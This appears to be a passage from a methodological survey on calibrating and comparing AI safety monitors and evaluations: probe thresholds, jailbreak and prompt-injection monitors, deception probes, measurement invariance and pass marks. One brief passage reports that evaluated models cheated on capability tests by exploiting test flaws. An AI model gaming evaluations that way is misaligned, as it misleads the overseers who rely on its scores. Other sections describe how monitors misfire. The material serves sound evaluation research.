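3. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe's direction.
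4. To score a new text, they multiply its activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the products.

Real models have thousands of activation numbers per token. Suppose there were only two, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful texts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

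Researchers set the threshold using separate labeled data. They often score a set of harmless texts and choose the value that only 5% of them exceed, which fixes the false-positive rate. They can instead fix the detection rate by choosing the value that 95% of harmful texts exceed.

Choosing the layer also uses up data, and it can inflate a probe's score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) chose layers for random directions from the same 17 candidates as for their real probe. The random directions reached an average AUROC of 0.71 on test data, so 0.71 is a fairer baseline for that probe than 0.5.

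### A shift that AUROC misses

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless texts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false positives. In a new domain, every score is 0.8 higher. The probe ranks the new texts as well as before, but the threshold is now only 0.845 above the mean for harmless texts, so it flags about 20% of them.

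The last column of the table shows a different change, in which every score doubles.

| | Original domain | All scores 0.8 higher | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positives, threshold 1.645 | 5% | 20% | 21% |
| Harmful texts detected, threshold 1.645 | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| False positives, threshold 2.326 | 1% | 6% | 12% |

A new threshold fixes both cases (2.445 after the shift and 3.29 after the doubling). If the scores had instead fallen by 0.8, the false positive rate would drop below 1%, but the probe would detect only 33% of harmful texts.

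### How far the comparison with invariance goes

The shift resembles a failure of scalar invariance, because texts with the same level of the trait get higher scores in one domain. The doubling resembles a failure of metric invariance, because one unit of the trait moves the score twice as far. AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A stable AUROC therefore doesn't establish metric invariance, which requires equal units.

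The analogy is also loose because invariance concerns cases with the same trait level, whereas a false-positive rate covers every case labeled harmless, however close to harmful it is. Suppose a probe measures how dangerous a text's subject is, and we apply it first to cooking questions and then to nurses' questions about overdoses. The nurses' questions are harmless, but their subject is more dangerous, so false positives will rise even if the probe measures danger identically in both domains.

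A probe gives each text a single score, like a test with one item, so a higher intercept cannot be distinguished from more of the trait. Several probes trained on different data could serve as separate items, but they might share a bias because they use the same activations.

### Twenty regulatory domains

Sadhu and colleagues tested how well a probe carries over between 20 domains of regulation and platform policy, such as health privacy and financial crime. Each case combined a rule with a scenario that complied with or violated it. For each domain, they fitted a difference-of-means probe to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and applied it to the other 19.

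The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and none of the 380 combinations fell below 0.79. The thresholds carried over less well. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in another, and the worst twentieth of combinations had rates of at least 26–31%. Sampling error alone can't explain rates that high. Most of the domains had 100 harmless cases to set the threshold and another 100 to test it, and with samples of that size, sampling error would push only about one combination in twenty above 10% or 11%.

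The scores probably carried over so well because the domains are similar. All the cases come from one dataset with one template, and the 20 directions were nearly the same. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a harder transfer, between four compliance datasets and seven safety benchmarks that label content as harmful or harmless. Probes trained on compliance averaged an AUROC of 0.552 on safety, and probes trained on safety averaged 0.476 on compliance, both close to chance.

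The second average combines very different scores. The safety-trained probe reached 0.784 on the original regulatory cases but only 0.294 on a finance dataset and 0.314 on a law dataset. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the probe usually scored compliant answers as more harmful than violating ones. Changing the threshold cannot correct this reversed order, and detecting it requires labeled cases from the new domain.

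A badly set threshold can also give a low F1 score to a model that ranks cases well. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of violations flagged. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On the regulatory cases, it had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 of 0.158. Its flags were usually correct, but it flagged only about 8% of violations because its threshold was set for safety rather than regulation. Recalibrating the threshold on all the available calibration data raised F1 to 0.804. A summary table in the paper lists this figure as the result for ten labeled pairs, but the detailed results give 0.766 for ten.

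### Detectors that ignore the rule

Whether a scenario is a violation depends on the rule, so a compliance detector's score should change when the rule does. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe after deleting the rule from every case, and its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Substituting a rule from a different domain also gave 0.955. Removing the scenario and keeping the rule lowered AUROC to 0.563.

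The probe may have responded to how bad a scenario sounds. A direction fitted to positive and negative movie reviews, with no compliance data, averaged 0.914 on the same cases.

To test this more strictly, the researchers wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. In one set, one rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below $1,000 for retail customers and below $5,000 for institutions, and the other swaps the limits. The scenarios are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Each scenario violates one rule and complies with the other, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer.

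| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, which receives the rule | 0.54 |
| 8B language model, one-word verdict | 0.51 |
| The same language model, reasoning first | 0.85 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard use fixed safety categories and never receive the rule, so they were bound to fail. Latent Policy Guard's result is more informative. It cited the correct rule 91–95% of the time, but only 7.1% of its verdicts changed when the researchers replaced a violated rule with one that permitted the same scenario. The last row comes from a sample of 40 sets, which is enough to show that the task is solvable.

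This is a failure of validity, and recalibration can't fix it. If a detector gives a scenario the same score under both rules, it will be wrong under one of them at any threshold. The detector could still pass an invariance test across all 20 domains if it used the same scale in each to measure how bad a scenario sounds.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Researchers often set thresholds on purpose-written prompts, which differ from what users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how this difference affects jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection, and applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

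A detector called MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Its false positive rate on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four older models. The table gives the results for a linear probe trained by logistic regression, with detection averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | False positives, ToxicChat | False positives, WildChat | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
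|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false positive rate back to around 5% or lower, but the detection rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Much of the probe's apparent success with the Dolly threshold had come from flagging more inputs overall, whether correctly or not.

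The small calibration set explains only part of the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that sampling error could plausibly raise the rate to about 9%, and most results were higher. The choice of Dolly may have exaggerated the problem for the probe and MTK, because their harmless reference examples included other Dolly prompts, which would make Dolly look unusually safe. But a detector based on how predictable the text is, which uses no reference examples, also had false-positive rates of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat. The shift can also be downward. On Mistral, a detector called HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

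A threshold with a safety margin can fail too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent for signs that it would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao chose thresholds that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but the two main activation-based monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the monitor with the lower rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high.

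### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In these calibration studies, a new threshold at least restores the false-positive rate. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a case where the ranking itself gets worse. Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes to five models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones, and set each threshold to detect about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 same-topic pairs of requests, such as one to deploy malware and one to analyze it during an authorized investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

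| | Broad test data | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests detected | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad data come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, so the probes weren't just reacting to alarming words. When Schwarz refitted the thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23–33%.

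The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83–93% of pairs. AUROC can still be much lower if each topic has its own baseline. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 on one topic and 3 and 2 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless request on the first topic scores above the harmful one on the second, so AUROC is 0.75 and no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. In the one-factor model, this corresponds to an intercept that depends on the topic.

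Some of the fall in AUROC would occur even with a perfectly invariant probe, because similar requests are harder to rank than very different ones. But the activations contained enough information for a much higher AUROC, since classifiers trained on some of the matched pairs reached 0.980–0.995 on the others in the three models Schwarz tested this way. The original training data probably caused much of the problem, because its harmful and everyday requests differed in topic as well as harmfulness, and a difference of means picks up both.

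### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations and the same 200 requests. On the broad test data, they were about as accurate as the original probes, detecting 92–97% of harmful requests and blocking none of the harmless ones. On the matched pairs, they made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of harmless requests but detecting only 20–67% of harmful ones.

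*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) gives a general argument for why this can happen. Training rewards a model for matching the labels, and many different functions can match them equally well. Two thermometers that rely on learned models could both pass the usual accuracy checks and still disagree by an amount that grows with the temperature. Žliobaitė proposes testing for "measurement stability", which requires equally legitimate versions of a learned instrument to agree wherever the quantity is the same. Neither accuracy on held-out data nor good calibration guarantees this.

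Deception probes can also perform worse on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.606 to 0.874, compared with 0.869 to 0.950 for probes trained on those datasets. Limiting the probe to about 14 well-chosen components of the activations raised its AUROC on the hardest dataset from 0.606 to about 0.83, so the role-playing data could support a better probe.

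They needed labels from the new dataset to choose those components, so the result is an upper limit rather than a ready solution. It suggests that the ordinary probe relied on surface features of the role-playing scenarios even though more general signs of deception were available.

### Why each model needs its own probe

A probe may not fit another model, since models can differ in how many layers they have and how many numbers represent each token. Even when these match, training gives each model its own coordinates, so the 500th number can have a different role in each. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a probe copied from one model to another picks up hardly any of the intended signal.

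Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Probes copied from one to the other performed at chance, even though the models have the same width and depth. The problem also affects models from the same family. *PRISM* (2026) has to fit a linear map between the activations of a smaller model and a larger one before it can transfer directions for changing a model's behavior. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe transferred between two small models with a similar map was about as accurate as one trained on the receiving model.

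Bakker and Louizos run a few hundred anchor texts through both models and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, which avoids fitting a map. A text might be 40 degrees from anchor 1 and 75 degrees from anchor 2 in both models, even though the underlying numbers are unrelated. The anchors play a similar role to anchor items in a DIF test, and the method assumes that they relate to other texts in roughly the same way in each model.

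Transferring probes between models often worked. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset of unsafe responses, and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another, when probes were transferred rather than trained and tested on the same model. The losses were larger when the researchers measured detection at a 10% false positive rate. One probe, which predicts whether a math solution will be correct, failed completely when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B. It scored 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was present but arranged differently.

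Refitting a probe for a new model often takes little work. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their compliance probe on nine models, including several fine-tuned versions, using ten labeled pairs to find each direction and more labeled data to choose the layer and threshold. AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.962 on every model. Each probe therefore ranks cases well within its own model, but a score of 2 on one model may not represent the same trait level as a score of 2 on another.

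### What matching false-positive rates equates

Since raw scores aren't comparable across models, evaluators can set each model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, say 5%. If they use the same harmless prompts for every model, those prompts will trigger alarms equally often in each. The models may still differ in the trait level at which an alarm occurs and in the share of harmful cases detected.

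Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on two models, and both thresholds are 1.645. Harmful cases average 2 on model A and 1 on model B, with the same standard deviation, so the probes detect 64% and 26% of them. If 10% of each model's responses are harmful, the alarm rates are

Model A: 0.64 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 10.9%

Model B: 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 7.1%

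Model B appears safer only because its probe is worse. With labeled harmful cases from both models, an evaluator could estimate the two detection rates and correct for them, as with the faithfulness judges. In one real example, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe detected far more jailbreaks on Llama 2 than on Vicuna at the same 5% target.

If a probe scores a model's own responses, the harmless cases also differ between models. One model's harmless responses may include many careful discussions of dangerous subjects, while another's may be mostly short refusals. A 5% rate is then calculated over different texts for each model, much as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is calculated over different questions.

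The rates must also share a unit. Gao points out that a 5% rate per check becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% per task if a harmless task involves ten independent checks. Two agents with the same rate per check can therefore have very different rates per task if one takes more steps. Checks within a task are usually correlated, so the true rate per task would often be below 40%, but the rate per check alone isn't enough to calculate it.

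Matching also requires enough harmless cases to estimate the rates. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent cases to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of harmless cases exceed a threshold. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance that none of the 59 would exceed the threshold is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Because the cases must be independent, ten checks from the same task count as one.

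## Whether fair comparison requires invariance, and whether models can be tested for it

Many psychometricians hold that researchers shouldn't compare groups' average scores until they have shown scalar invariance. Their argument has three premises.

1. A difference between two groups' average scores reflects a difference in the trait only if examinees with equal traits get equal expected scores in both groups.
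2. Researchers have to show that this condition holds and can't simply assume it.
3. If they haven't shown it, they shouldn't compare the averages.

Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues take this position on psychological questionnaires in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that comparisons between people and language models remain "uninterpretable" until researchers demonstrate scalar invariance or its equivalent for rating items. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, partly on the grounds that comparing populations requires invariance. They add that researchers can't assume invariance between language models either, because developers fine-tune them on different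 data.

Neither AI paper requires invariance for every use of a score. Lin doesn't require it in studies of a single model, and says only, in a table note, that comparisons between models may need it. Sühr and colleagues accept leaderboards as rankings of performance on a dataset, but object when people present the scores as measurements of a trait such as intelligence.

### Scores that define what they measure

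The premise about equal traits doesn't apply if the score isn't meant to reveal a trait. Suppose a company draws 1,000 requests at random from all the harmful requests its chatbot received last month. Model A fulfills 12% of them and model B 7%, each with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The company can conclude that A would have fulfilled more of last month's requests without knowing whether one trait or several produced the difference.

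Psychometricians call such a score *formative* because the items define the quantity. In a *reflective* score, a trait causes the answers. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of a survey that adds up units of alcohol. The total is meaningful even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine.

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that benchmark developers follow a similar logic without stating it. They collect many questions, hoping to represent every aspect of a skill. But a skill like mathematical reasoning is useful in infinitely many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions represents it. The company avoids this problem because last month's requests form a finite list. HarmBench's requests were not drawn from such a list, so the share that a model fulfills describes only those requests.

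A formative score also needs explicit weights. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Suppose one model gets 80% in law and 40% in chemistry, and another gets 60% and 70%. The first leads by 74% to 61% if every question counts equally, but the second leads by 65% to 60% if the two subjects count equally. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, and the choice between them depends on what the score is meant to measure.

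The grading still has to treat every model alike. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading error in the math benchmark GSM8K in which "$7" counted as correct but "$7.00" did not. A model that usually writes out the cents would lose points for correct answers.

Option order can have a similar effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios that each offer two acceptable choices. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side, such as the secular one. The study kept the order of the options fixed, and the side that counts toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where that side could be identified (91.5%).

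Suppose models A and B both have a clear preference on 80% of the items, and half of those preferences count toward the score. On the other 20%, A always picks the second option and B picks at random. If the 91.5% holds for all items, their scores are

Model A: 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.915 = 58%

Model B: 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 50%

The 8-point gap comes entirely from the order of the options. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its records don't give the number of items or name the models tested.

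Didenko and colleagues also found that the models kept a similar ranking across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This doesn't rule out an order effect, because a habit that raised model A's score in every condition would also help keep the ranking stable.

Factor analysis can't settle such questions for a formative score. Sokolov (2021) notes in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that the items don't have to correlate, so the usual tests of model fit don't apply. The score has to rest on its definition, including the list of tasks, the weights and the grading rule. Once these are fixed, an evaluator can compare what two models did on the specified tasks. Concluding that model A is generally less cautious would treat caution as a trait, which requires invariance.

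### Whether failed tests show real bias

Researchers who compare values across countries have long disagreed about invariance tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, argued that many failed tests don't show that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attributed most failures to an arithmetic effect of scales with a fixed top and bottom, which arises when the groups' averages are far apart.

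Suppose, for example, that every prompt in a refusal test has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 in two model families, so the test is invariant. Family A's models all have trait levels close to 0, and family B's are all close to 3. Around 0, the refusal rate rises by about 25 percentage points per unit of the trait. Around 3, models already refuse 95% of the time, so the rate rises by only about 4.5 points. A researcher who fits the straight-line one-factor model will find loadings of 0.25 and 0.045 and reject metric invariance, although each prompt works identically in both families.

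Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that factor models for yes/no and rating items already deal with this problem. In the example, fitting the S-shaped curve would recover the same discrimination and difficulty in both families. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to distrust linear tests on such items, but not to give up invariance testing. The curve can still be hard to estimate for safety benchmarks, because a family that refuses almost everything provides few failures.

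Welzel and colleagues also argued that their index of values relates to other variables as theory predicts, and that this matters more than passing an invariance test. Meuleman and colleagues objected that relying on such evidence means assuming the scores are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another reply, used simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles to argue that results can fit a theory and still be biased.

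The objection is convincing for comparisons of averages. If a grading rule adds 0.10 to every score in family B, the correlation between those scores and the models' behavior in deployment stays the same. The test predicts behavior equally well in each family, but the comparison between their averages is off by 0.10.

A better check is to compare models from both families that have the same score on a reliable test. If family B's models fulfill harmful requests more often in deployment, the test probably overstates their tendency to refuse. This check requires that both families receive similar requests and that their deployment behavior is graded the same way.

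In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and colleagues offered a mathematical proof of the arithmetic effect and criticised especially the "mainstream version" of multi-group factor analysis. This narrower criticism is compatible with Meuleman and colleagues' point about better models. Welzel and colleagues' case for prediction supports using a score to study relationships within a group, but it doesn't show that group averages are comparable.

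### Whether a failed test should block the comparison

Other critics object to the rule that researchers shouldn't compare averages when a test of invariance fails. Bratt quotes Funder and Gardiner, who in 2024 called the tone of these discussions "prohibitionist". They worry that the rule disadvantages researchers who collect data in several countries compared with those who stay on their own campus. Bratt also cites Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who argued in 2023 that a statistical test can't replace the harder work of showing that a measure means the same thing in each group.

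An average difference can be meaningful even when the difference varies across items, just as a drug can have an average effect although it helps some patients more than others. In the earlier five-task example, giving the fifth task its own intercept removed it from the comparison and reduced family B's lead. If the fifth task belongs in the test, this adjustment makes the result less valid.

With three families, the adjustment can also make the comparisons inconsistent. If family B's lead over A depends on tasks 1 to 4, and C's lead over B depends on tasks 2 to 5, the two leads may not add up to C's lead over A.

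Bratt tested how much such adjustments matter, using 546,954 people's answers to European Social Survey questions about social and political trust in 39 countries. By the usual cutoffs, the data gave some support for metric invariance across countries but none for scalar invariance. Even so, simple country averages correlated at 0.983 or higher with scores adjusted by the alignment method in every round of the survey.

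Agreement was sometimes weaker for changes over time within one country. For political trust, the correlation was 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. The simple averages also had narrower confidence intervals than the adjusted scores, so they may make small differences look too certain.

These correlations don't show that either kind of score is unbiased, because both come from the same answers. The survey's tenth round shows how both kinds of score can share a bias. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, but there was no such drop in countries that kept interviewers. People may have given more flattering answers when an interviewer was present.

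Bratt's invariance test didn't detect the problem, most likely because the change lowered the answers to all the questions by similar amounts. The test flagged 6.9% of the loadings and intercepts for social trust in the tenth round, compared with 7.6% in the ninth and 11.4% in the eleventh.

Invariance tests do not detect a bias shared by all the items. This is a serious problem for the premise that researchers must show invariance before comparing averages, because researchers who applied it literally could never compare them, even after passing every test.

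A more practical approach is to ask how large a bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose two families' refusal scores differ by 0.30, and a comparison with human labels suggests that grading bias shifts this difference by at most 0.10 in either direction. If grading is the only source of bias, the real difference is between 0.20 and 0.40, so it is clear which family refuses more. If the scores differ by only 0.05, a bias of the same size could reverse the order. Large gaps can therefore be informative without invariance if evaluators have outside evidence about the size of the bias.

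How strict the invariance standard should be also depends on the decision. *The mismeasure of culture* traces invariance standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, and argues that they rarely suit comparative research in psychology. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance shouldn't be a precondition for comparison, but questions the proposal to rely on correlations with external indices instead. An evaluator choosing between two particular AI models is more like a university selecting students than a researcher describing cultures, so the case for relaxing the standard is weaker for that choice.

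### Too few models, and too closely related

Evaluators may not have enough models to test for invariance. The HarmBench audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, whereas the survey studies behind most invariance methods have hundreds or thousands of people in each group.

Adding fine-tuned versions of the same models helps less than the numbers suggest. If models come in clusters of equal size, the effective number of independent models is roughly

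effective number = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between models in the same cluster. If the MMLU study's 1,000 models form 50 clusters of 20, they are worth about 95 independent models when ρ is 0.5, and about 55 when ρ is 0.9. The true numbers could be lower still, because different sizes within a family are also related.

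Researchers can allow for this by treating each lineage (a pretrained model and everything derived from it) as one cluster. But the standard corrections need about 50 clusters. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, each its own cluster, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few clusters.

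Another option is a permutation test, which reassigns whole lineages between the groups and compares the observed difference with the differences from every possible division. With three lineages in each group, there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%. The test therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many fine-tuned versions each lineage contains. With four lineages in each group, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is about 3%.

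### What the models are a sample of

Sühr and colleagues raise the more basic problem that language models have no agreed population. The makers of a personality test can calibrate it on a sample of, say, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. For language models, researchers don't agree on what counts as one examinee. Some treat each model as an individual, others treat it as a population of possible answers, and others create many examinees by giving one model different personas.

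A public leaderboard isn't an obvious substitute for a population. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, many of them built on a few pretrained ones. An item's apparent difficulty therefore depends partly on which models people choose to fine-tune. Suppose 60% of a leaderboard's models descend from Llama, and 80% of those pass an item while 40% of the others do. The overall pass rate is 64%, but it would be 48% if Llama models made up only 20% of the list.

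The problem is smaller if the evaluator cares only about particular models. An evaluator who tests every model a developer currently offers has no larger group of current models to generalize to. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items and variation between runs, and more items and runs can reduce it. But a test that works the same way for two current models may work differently for next month's model. Sühr and colleagues suggest that, because models change so quickly, the field may need methods that don't depend on a defined population.

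### Traits that some models may lack

Invariance tests compare how groups express a trait, so they assume that every group has it. Sühr and colleagues compare testing a language model for human personality to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show 0, but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

A similar problem can arise with traits that seem natural for AI models. Suppose the models in one family have had no refusal training and answer every harmful request. They could have a very low tendency to refuse, or no such tendency at all. Factor analysis can't distinguish the two, because items that every model answers in the same way have no correlations to analyze. A formative score still works, since the family fulfilled 100% of the requests under either explanation.

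Lin advises naming the trait after the behavior the test records. A test of how models structure their answers, for example, could measure "response-organization tendency" instead of conscientiousness. A narrow name makes it easier to say whether two models have the same trait. But Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which about 22% didn't define what they measured. They also leave safety evaluation out of their framework, because the correct response can depend on context and values.

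### Failing to find a difference

With few models, even a badly biased item can pass an invariance test, as in the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example, where an odds ratio of 3.8 wasn't significant.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that an item is fair. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter. For example, the Educational Testing Service's limit for negligible differential item functioning (DIF) corresponds to about 0.43 in log-odds. With this limit, the item passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.43 and 0.43. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

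| Estimated difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0 at 5% | Equivalent within 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.62 to 1.02 | no | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.36 | yes | yes |

An ordinary DIF test would pass the item in the first row and flag the one in the second. The equivalence test does the opposite, because the first item's bias could still be large, while the second's is almost certainly small.

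Even if the estimated difference is exactly 0, showing that an item is equivalent across model families takes about 120 independent models in each family when half the models pass the item. When 90% pass, as is common on refusal benchmarks, it takes about 330. No developer has released that many independent models, so no one can currently show equivalence between developers item by item.

*Penalized estimation* makes better use of small samples. It estimates a group difference for every item but subtracts a penalty from the model's fit in proportion to the total size of these differences. In the simplest case, this moves each estimate toward 0 by a fixed amount, stopping at 0, which removes small, noisy differences and keeps large ones. For example, with a penalty of 0.3, raw differences of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.2 become 0, 0 and 0.9.

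An estimate of 0 from this method doesn't prove that an item is fair, because the penalty pulls estimates toward 0. Like the alignment method, this method works best when most items are fair and a few are badly biased. If nearly every item has a small bias, a penalty on the squared differences is more suitable, since it shrinks all of them without setting any to exactly 0. With few items, the data usually can't show which assumption is right. An evaluator can try both penalties and report whether the gap between the groups changes.

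Experiments on individual models avoid many of these problems. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene on models in ways that they can't on people, for example by changing the order of the answer options or by fine-tuning every model on the test task so that all are equally prepared. In the GYROval example, reversing the options on every item would lower model A's score from 58% to 42% and leave model B's at 50%. Each model then averages 50% across the two orders, so the false gap disappears. Using both orders doubles the amount of testing, but it works with just two models and needs no assumptions about a population. It removes only the bias from option order, so other suspected biases would need their own experiments.

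## Consequences for safety evaluations, thresholds and monitors

How much invariance an evaluator needs depends on how they use the score. Evaluators commonly rank models, apply the same pass mark to every model, track one model across versions, or reuse a monitor on a new model or domain.

| Use | What has to hold | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models from different families | Scalar invariance, plus equal error variances for refusal rates and other averages of yes/no items | Models with similar scores end up in the wrong order |
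| Applying one pass mark | The same, at least for scores near the mark | An unsafe model passes or a safe one fails |
| Tracking versions of one model | The same between versions, or a bias that stays constant | A new writing style or setup looks like a change in safety |
| Reusing a monitor and its threshold | The same distribution of scores at each trait level, and a similar mix of cases | The monitor misses harm or raises too many false alarms |

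All four uses also require configural invariance.

### Rankings and test setups

A ranking can be unfair even when every model takes the same test, because the software around the test can suit one model better than another. On ARC-AGI-3, where models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, between Astra's two scores.

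Fable leads Astra by 8.7 points when both use the standard setup. Astra leads by 21 points if we compare its 100% on a setup adapted to it with Fable's 79% on the standard setup, but that comparison is unfair because Fable had no adapted setup. The standard comparison may also be unfair, because the adapted setup raised Astra's score by 29.7 points, more than three times Fable's lead. A setup adapted to Fable might also raise its score a lot.

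The right setup depends on the decision. A company that will run both models in the standard setup can use those scores directly. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability should put similar effort into finding the best setup for each model, because a malicious user could search for it too.

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 tasks, but one completes 10 of its 60 by exploiting a flaw in the test. That model solved only 50 tasks as intended.

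### One pass mark for every model

Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 0.90 on a test of refusing harmful requests. The grader misclassifies some refusals from model family B, so B's models score 0.03 lower than equally safe models from family A. A model from family A scores 0.92 and passes, but the regulator blocks an equally safe model from family B because it scores 0.89.

Which decision is wrong depends on which family the regulator studied to set the pass mark of 0.90. If it was family A, blocking the B model is a mistake, because its score would be 0.92 on A's scale. If it was family B, passing the A model is the mistake, because its score would be 0.89 on B's scale.

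Neither a longer test nor repeated runs would remove the offset. The family changes the verdict only for models that would score between 0.90 and 0.93 on A's scale, so the damage depends on how many models are in that range. If scores on that scale are normally distributed with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.03, about 38% of models are. With a mean of 0.80 and the same standard deviation, only about 0.04% are.

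A safety margin can prevent such arbitrary decisions. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires AI developers to use safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the regulator thinks grading could shift any score by up to 0.03, it could pass models that score at least 0.93, reject those below 0.87 and test the rest further. The models with 0.92 and 0.89 would then both get further testing. This takes more work and delays safe models in the middle range.

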